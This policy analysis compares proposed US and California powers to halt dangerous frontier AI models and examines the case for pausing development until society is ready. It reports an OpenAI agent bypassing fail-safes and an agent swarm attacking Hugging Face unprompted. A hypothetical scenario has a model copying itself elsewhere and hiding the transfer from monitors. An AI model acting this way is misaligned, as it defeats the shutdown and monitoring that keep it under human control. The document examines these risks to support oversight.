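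Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, took a similar view, calling Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and saying it went further than anything other leading developers had offered, but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft in a statement to AFP, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The spokesperson said it would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and require developers to test their models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

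Yeni Şafak also accuses Anthropic of contradicting itself, because the draft would override some state laws on AI, although the company said in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two positions are consistent if AEGIS counts as a strong federal law, but a state that wanted to act faster than a federal judge would have good reason to argue that it doesn't.

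Anthropic may also have influenced the Senate bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* cites Punchbowl's sources as saying that disagreements with the company put an agreement among the three senators on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions. The sources are anonymous, but their account of the objection fits the limits that Anthropic later put in its own draft.

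### A judge before or after the halt

Requiring a judge's approval before a shutdown would prevent an official from closing a service on weak evidence or out of a grudge. The judge would be independent of the administration, and the government would have to put its case in writing, which Lutnick did not do in June. Customers would keep the service until the judge ruled.

Requiring a court order would delay a shutdown when delay may be dangerous. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay need not be long if the government has its evidence ready. But a judge who has never dealt with a frontier model would have to assess technical claims very quickly. The judge would probably trust one side's experts, and the developer usually has more of them.

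Under Lieu's bill, a court could review a shutdown only after it had been ordered. The company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The shutdown would stay in force during that time. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of it, but the bill does not specify what standard of proof the court should apply.

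The FRONTIER Act delays court review even longer. A developer would have 10 days after a provisional order to request a hearing at the Commerce Department, which would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The department would have to share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. This is much better than the verbal briefing Anthropic received. But the Secretary could choose the officer who runs the hearing, so the department would be judging its own decision.

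Until the Secretary made a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline, the developer might never get a ruling on whether there had been enough evidence to halt its model.

Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary stop a model at once but requiring the department to justify the order to a judge within a few days. If the judge was not persuaded, the order would end.

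### California's change of mind

California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years before Congress considered one. Senate Bill 1047 would have made the largest developers build a kill switch, accept outside safety audits and face clearer liability for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. In 2025 he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

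After the summer's attacks, Newsom told state agencies to study a kill switch and several other parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He is a likely presidential candidate, and CalMatters links his change of mind to growing public alarm. But the evidence had also changed, since developers had admitted that their agents were breaking into other companies.

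Newsom published the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that state officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would apply during court review, but the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what had happened.

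The state would step in only if a company would not or could not contain a dangerous system. This condition is sensible because the developer knows its own systems and can usually act faster than officials. It also gives the company a reason to cooperate.

A legal order is of little use without a working shutdown procedure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that bypassed several fail-safes before someone stopped it manually. According to the newspaper Al Bayan, California would require developers to prepare their shutdown procedures with the cloud companies that host their models, and independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The newspaper acknowledges that models already running on servers outside the developer's control are difficult to disable.

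CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations, one of which is that the state might assign evaluators to developers so that companies could not choose their own. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR had told a state Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Having the state assign evaluators would address this conflict of interest, which Anthropic's draft leaves in place.

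California also wants the power to limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders goes furthest. Tom's Hardware reports that he proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. His proposal would ban this development in advance, while the others would interrupt a particular model because of a particular danger. A criminal ban would need a precise definition of superintelligence so that researchers would know which experiments were crimes.

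### A dangerous finding on a Friday

Suppose an independent evaluator discovers on a Friday that a widely used hosted model can get past its developer's controls. In a test, the model copies itself to another computer and hides the transfer from the monitoring software. It has not yet done this outside the test. The developer could switch the model off within minutes, but disputes the result and keeps the service running over the weekend.

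Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could not order a shutdown yet, because the model escaped during structured testing and that is not a covered incident. If the model then hid its activity from the monitoring software while working for a real customer on Saturday, the department could order a shutdown that day. The company would have until Monday to ask the department to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime.

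Under the FRONTIER Act, if the evaluator judged that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it could inform the Commerce Secretary on Friday evening and would have to do so by Monday afternoon, 72 hours after the finding. The evaluator and the Secretary would have to connect the model's ability to escape to possible deaths or damage on the required scale, which would not be difficult if the model was also good at hacking. The Secretary could then halt the model immediately and give the company a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

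Anthropic's draft would also give the evaluator 72 hours to report, but according to CNA, that period begins when the assessment is complete. An evaluator that made a finding halfway through a month of testing might therefore not have to report it for weeks. Once the Commerce Department had the report, its lawyers would have to persuade a judge in Washington to issue an order. With a clear demonstration, they might get one on Monday night. If the judge wanted to hear the company's experts first, the model could stay online for days.

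The Senate negotiators' duty of care would let the Commerce Secretary ask the developer to prove that its precautions were reasonable, which would be hard after this test. The published reports do not specify how much time the developer would get to answer or whether the Secretary could stop the model while waiting.

California's plan fits the case best. Al Bayan reports that developers would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, so the state would hear by Saturday if the company agreed that the finding showed such a risk. A serious risk of losing human control would be enough to justify a halt, and officials would not have to estimate deaths or damage. Because the company had refused to act, the state could order it to disable the model immediately, and the company could ask a judge to suspend the order. If the evaluator was wrong, the company would lose some business until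 the judge ruled or officials withdrew the order.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by late September. The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors of both House bills will probably have to reintroduce them.

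They will do so in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry.

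Some Republican support is likely, since both House bills already have Republican sponsors. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Even some developers might support an emergency power with a time limit and a proper appeal, if they would rather follow a known procedure than receive another unexpected letter.

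State law may be the hardest part of any deal. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It does not mention state shutdown orders, so California could perhaps still create its emergency power, but the state would lose much of the information it needs to decide when to use that power. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted Congress to set minimum requirements and let states go further.

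California could act first. Its legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with legislators to turn the recommendations into law. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, a state order to shut down a model could affect users everywhere.

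## The argument that society is not ready

The emergency powers proposed in Congress and California would let a government stop a model because of a particular danger. Some researchers, campaigners and developers want a broader delay for advanced AI because they think society has not caught up with it. They disagree about what has to catch up, and so about how long the delay should last.

### The premises

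The argument has four premises:

1. Building or releasing the system now would risk serious harm.
2. Preparations by other people would make that harm much less likely or less severe.
3. A delay would give those people enough time to prepare, and they would use it.
4. Being prepared is worth more than the delay costs.

The conclusion is that developers should hold the system back until the preparations are complete.

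The second premise separates this argument from the case for a permanent ban, since someone who thinks no preparation could ever make a system safe has no reason to wait for society to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses the third premise, which is the easiest to overlook, to explain why he now wants a slowdown when he thought the idea "made little sense" in 2023. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

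His point applies to research on controlling AI, but less to other preparations. With extra time in 2023, legislators could have set up a regulator and hospitals could have updated their software, whatever AI models were like then.

### Five kinds of unreadiness

"Not ready" can refer to at least five things, and each needs its own test. The waits in the table are rough estimates.

| What is not ready | Possible test of readiness | Likely wait |
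|---|---|---|
| Technical defences | Maintainers have repaired most known serious flaws in critical software | Months to a few years |
| Law and institutions | A public body can test a model and block it, subject to review by a court | One to several years |
| Workers | People who lose their jobs to AI can get an income and find other work | Years, perhaps decades |
| Public consent | A legislature or a referendum approves further development | At least until the next vote, possibly forever |
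| The science of controlling AI | Researchers can predict how a model will behave in situations they have not tested | Unknown |

These versions also call for different responses. If software defences are not ready, a developer can train the model and give it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If nobody knows how to control the model, restricting who can use it is not enough, because it can escape from the laboratory before its release. If the concern is that workers will be replaced, stopping one model achieves little, since employers can go on replacing people with the models they already have. Wage insurance or limits on particular uses would address that more directly.

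The fifth version belongs here, although it resembles a complaint about a defective product, because every developer lacks the knowledge in question. A Google DeepMind researcher known as Xerxes, who signed a July 2026 letter on the subject, explained that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters".

### Calls for a delay from 2023 to 2025

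The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the best-known early version of this argument in March 2023. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the pause would not cover systems already on the market.

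The signatories combined several versions of the argument. They worried about propaganda, jobs and loss of control, and wanted new regulators, a system of auditing, liability for harm and institutions able to cope with economic disruption. They said developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Six months might have been long enough for the laboratories to agree on shared safety protocols, the signatories' more immediate aim, but it was too short for any government to build the institutions they listed. In the end, developers went on training larger models.

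In October 2024, Miles Brundage made a more general claim when he resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that "the world is also not ready", which Futurism used as the title of its article. He left to influence AI's development from outside the industry and wasn't asking for a halt.

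In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting it: broad agreement among scientists that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 15,000 people had signed the statement by the day of its release (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Setting conditions instead of a date is an improvement on the first letter, but the statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure buy-in, so two signatories could disagree about whether the conditions had been met.

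The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft international agreement that supplied some of the practical details. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The limits would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk, but the draft is much less precise about when to lift them than about how to enforce them.

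### The developers' version in 2026

In 2026 the companies building frontier models adopted the argument themselves. In January Amodei wrote in an essay that it was "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity" to wield AI's power. Quartz read the essay partly as an attempt to position his company. In June his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

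The same month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and research on control could keep up. The company worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic expected to pause if other developers near the frontier also did so and everyone could verify it. It thought a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less, because it would only change which company was ahead.

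On 28 July employees of several leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, who reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare these tools without necessarily using them yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and numbered 1,224 by the following day.

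The signatories were a small share of the workforce. By one count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Many employees may never have seen the letter, and a LinkedIn total includes people who don't work on models, so the figures are weak evidence of how the others felt. The seniority of the signatories is better evidence that the worry was common among people who knew the technology well.

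Nate Soares of MIRI thought the employees' wording was too timid. They had written that society might need to buy time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Soares doubted that security measures or oversight would be any use against a superintelligence that could improve itself. His criticism shows that people who want different things can sign the same sentence, whether they worry about present-day hacking or expect human extinction.

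Amodei asked for a slowdown in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He wanted companies to keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, with outside evaluators working inside the companies to check that they did.

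### Whether the wait would ever end

Critics of the argument can object that society will never be completely ready. Software will always have flaws, some workers will always lose their jobs, and scientists rarely all agree. A government that dislikes a developer could use any of these as a reason to keep the developer's product off the market indefinitely.

Supporters can answer by naming the preparation needed, how progress will be measured and who will certify it. Anthropic accepted in June that a credible pause needs a defined trigger, a condition for lifting it and an adjudicator, but it did not propose any. In a clarification quoted in *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, Brundage distinguished whether the world is ready now from whether it is on track to be ready "at the relevant time". A society that is unready today does not need a delay if it will finish preparing before the dangerous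 system arrives. Supporters of a halt therefore have to estimate both dates.

On 30 November, Amodei moved closer to a definite rule. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that AI's risks depend on how people build and govern it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposals for a law. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Regulators could also block models whose capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggested no values for them.

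Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days as an experiment. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found it so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow before AI reached the most dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days total only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the legislative proposal, would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. The proposal is therefore much more serious than Anthropic's experiment, although developers could make up some of the lost time between waits.

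Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay probably cost the company more than the 14-day rule will.

A halt could also have a time limit that its supporters must justify extending, like the 90-day orders in the FRONTIER Act. At each renewal, they would have to show that people were using the time to prepare. If nobody is preparing, the third premise is false and a longer halt only postpones the harm, which is a reason to end it even though the danger remains.

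### Whether rivals would wait

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, made the usual objection on CNBC in October. MeriTalk quotes him as saying there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing the technology if the United States slowed down. Companies face the same problem with each other. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race each other. Each still does better by racing, because it gains the lead if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other races, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, as does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause and announced his own AI company that July.

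An enforceable agreement lets a laboratory slow down without worrying that its rival is racing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the employees' letter as a request for help building the tools for a slowdown. A national law could bind American companies fairly easily, but an international agreement is harder. Anthropic pointed out that governments have verified arms-control treaties before, but only after decades of work, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with.

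Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed keen on a slowdown in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

Amodei's answer is to slow down by less than America's lead over China. He would protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, guarding models against theft and preventing unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks this lead is too short. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so an international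 agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to convince China that it is serious. It would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible.

They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, which nobody knows. The objection is weaker for technical defences, because a delay of a few months can be useful even if a rival catches up by the end. A delay of many years without an agreement would mostly give the lead to someone else, who may be less careful.

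### Whether society can learn without using AI

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Both sides can use the dilemma. Supporters of a halt emphasise the second half and want to act before everyone depends on the technology. OpenAI emphasised the first half in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which argued for releasing successively more powerful systems so that people and institutions could experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write rules based on what they had seen. The company also thought a gradual transition to AGI would be safer than a sudden one. A long halt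 could make the eventual change more abrupt if developers kept improving models in private.

There is good evidence that people learn from release. Specialists spent thousands of hours testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon's researchers found a way around one of them within days. By contrast, delaying GPT-2 for nine months could not have prepared anyone for the problems of a model that can hack.

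But learning does not always require releasing a model to everybody. Researchers can study a dangerous model in a laboratory, and a few thousand selected users can reveal many of its flaws. Amodei's comparison with bacteria shows why scientists need powerful models to study, which supports building them more than selling them. Small trials are a poor substitute for wide release when studying effects that appear only when millions of people use a system, such as emotional dependence on chatbots or changes in hiring.

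Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. For AI, this supports releasing a hosted model in stages and counts against publishing the weights of a model whose dangers nobody has measured. Halts can also be hard to reverse if an agency dismantles its testing team or a company deletes the model. The remedy fails if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe, which is why people who fear extinction find gradual deployment unconvincing.

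### Resilience or restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative to delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They would therefore work on resilience, meaning defences that limit harm whichever model causes it, such as better software security and screening of DNA orders. They consider restricting access fragile, because one leak or one determined competitor defeats it. They also argue that it concentrates power in the few companies that keep access and leaves everyone else with less experience of the technology.

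Defences last longer than a halt. A repaired flaw stays repaired when the next model arrives, while halting one model protects nobody from a similar model made by someone else. But building defences takes time, and a short halt can provide it. A halt conflicts with building defences only if it takes tools away from defenders or if politicians treat it as a substitute for the defences. The June order against Anthropic took tools away from defenders by cutting off the security teams that used Claude Mythos 5.

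The disagreement about speed matters more. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, society will get most of the time it needs to prepare without a halt. Amodei expects a dangerous swarm within a year, which is too soon for most of the defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for his view, because it arose from a developer's own test and did not depend on slow adoption. However, it caused little damage, so it does not show that a catastrophe is close.

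### How many flaws a delay would fix

A simple calculation shows what a delay could achieve for software defences. Suppose a developer withholds a hosted model that can find and exploit flaws, and that open-weight models reach the same ability 4 to 7 months later. Attackers will then have the ability anyway, so the useful delay is as long as the lag. Suppose also that maintainers fix half of the remaining flaws every 3 months. After *t* months, with a half-life of *h* months, the share they have fixed is:

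share fixed = 1 − (1/2)^(t/h)

At this rate, maintainers would fix about 60% of the flaws in 4 months (1 − (1/2)^(4/3)) and about 80% in 7 months. So a delay as long as the lag would let them fix most of the flaws.

The half-life of 3 months is an assumption, and the results of Anthropic's programme for defenders suggest that it is too short for open-source software. By 22 May, about six weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. If Anthropic had reported them all on the first day, the half-life would be about 6.7 months. It reported many of them later, so the true half-life for these flaws was probably shorter.

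The November figures are much worse. Maintainers had fixed 217 flaws, and 4,866 reported ones were still open. If the average report had been with them for only two months, the half-life would be about 32 months. The public vulnerability catalogue suggests that Anthropic's ledger may omit about half of the fixes. Doubling the count to correct for this would reduce the half-life to about 16 months.

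| Assumption | Half-life | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 months | 60% | 80% |
| Serious open-source flaws reported by May | 6.7 months | 34% | 52% |
| All reported flaws in November, with fixes doubled | 16 months | 16% | 26% |
| All reported flaws in November | 32 months | 8% | 14% |

None of these half-lives comes from tracking each flaw from report to repair, as a proper measurement would. Well-staffed organisations such as Mozilla also repaired flaws much faster than volunteers did. A delay can therefore protect users of well-funded software quite well but do little for everyone else.

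The result also depends on which model catches up first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on one simulated attack about a month after that result was published. If the useful delay ended then, maintainers would fix only about 21% of the flaws, even with the original half-life of 3 months. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with its own safeguards, so it helped attackers less than an equally capable open model would have.

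Several simplifications bias the answer in different directions. Maintainers usually fix the worst flaws first, so fixing 50% of them may remove more than half of the danger. Some attacks also need several flaws at once. If an attack needs three flaws, and each independently has a 60% chance of being fixed, the attack has only about a 6% chance of still working. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and a patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to find what a patch fixed.

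In this formula, halving the half-life has the same effect as doubling the delay. Anthropic concluded in June that the bottleneck in cyber defence had moved from finding flaws to patching them. Paying more people to repair open-source software would therefore do more good than waiting a few more months, and it would keep helping after rival models arrived.

### Who gains while others wait

Delaying a model's public release rarely delays access for everyone. The developer can still use the model in-house, and selected partners get a head start on their competitors. If the developer also uses the model to build a better one, its lead over the public may grow during the delay.

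Open-weight models are the obvious way to prevent this concentration, and some companies defended them in another open letter in July, which Anthropic did not sign. Willison records the company's response three days later, in which Amodei repeated his warnings about authoritarian governments, cyberattacks and biological attacks. He also said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. But a developer that sells only hosted models profits when its free competitors look dangerous.

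Many commentators suspected the developers' motives for this kind of reason. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic made its June proposal days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. The Scientific American headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* suggests that others doubted the warning itself.

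A company's motive for making an argument is a good reason to examine who bears the burden of the restrictions it supports, but it does not settle whether the argument's premises are true. A rule that restricts only the public's access to a model favours the developer, though much of that advantage disappears if the rule also restricts the developer's own use. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict both, since it would stop a company from immediately using its best model to get further ahead. Outside evaluators would have to confirm that the company was obeying the rule, because nobody else could see how it was using the model.

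### Who may judge readiness

Even a well-defined test needs someone with the authority to apply it. The 2023 letter said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. Dave Karpf raised the same problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

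Amodei seems to accept much of this. He wrote in September that society must have a say and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. By November he wanted binding rules, arguing that one company ignoring a voluntary standard could endanger everyone. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Casar was unimpressed by another essay and repeated his demand for a law banning "AI too powerful for humans to control".

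If legislatures are too slow to govern AI, as Amodei's comparison with Treebeard implies, they may also be too slow to decide whether society is ready for it. The best solution is to divide the work. A legislature can decide in advance which dangers justify a delay and how much risk is acceptable, since these are political questions, and would then not have to debate each new model. An expert agency can measure whether a model or a set of defences meets the standard, and a court can check that the agency has stayed within its powers. The Irish Times reported that, after the June order, Anthropic asked for something similar, a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

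A poll gives some idea of what the public would want such a law to do. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, shortly before it published the statement on superintelligence. It found that 64% felt "superhuman AI" should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the survey described as fast, unregulated development. Greg Colbourn quoted these results in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025).

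The poll is reasonable evidence that few Americans wanted developers to carry on without rules, but weaker evidence of support for any particular delay. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and people who would never accept it. The institute that commissioned the survey campaigns for a prohibition, and the phrase "fast, unregulated" makes the alternative sound unattractive. Pollsters would learn more by asking how long people would wait for a new medicine that AI might discover, or whether they would still support a delay if China refused to join it.
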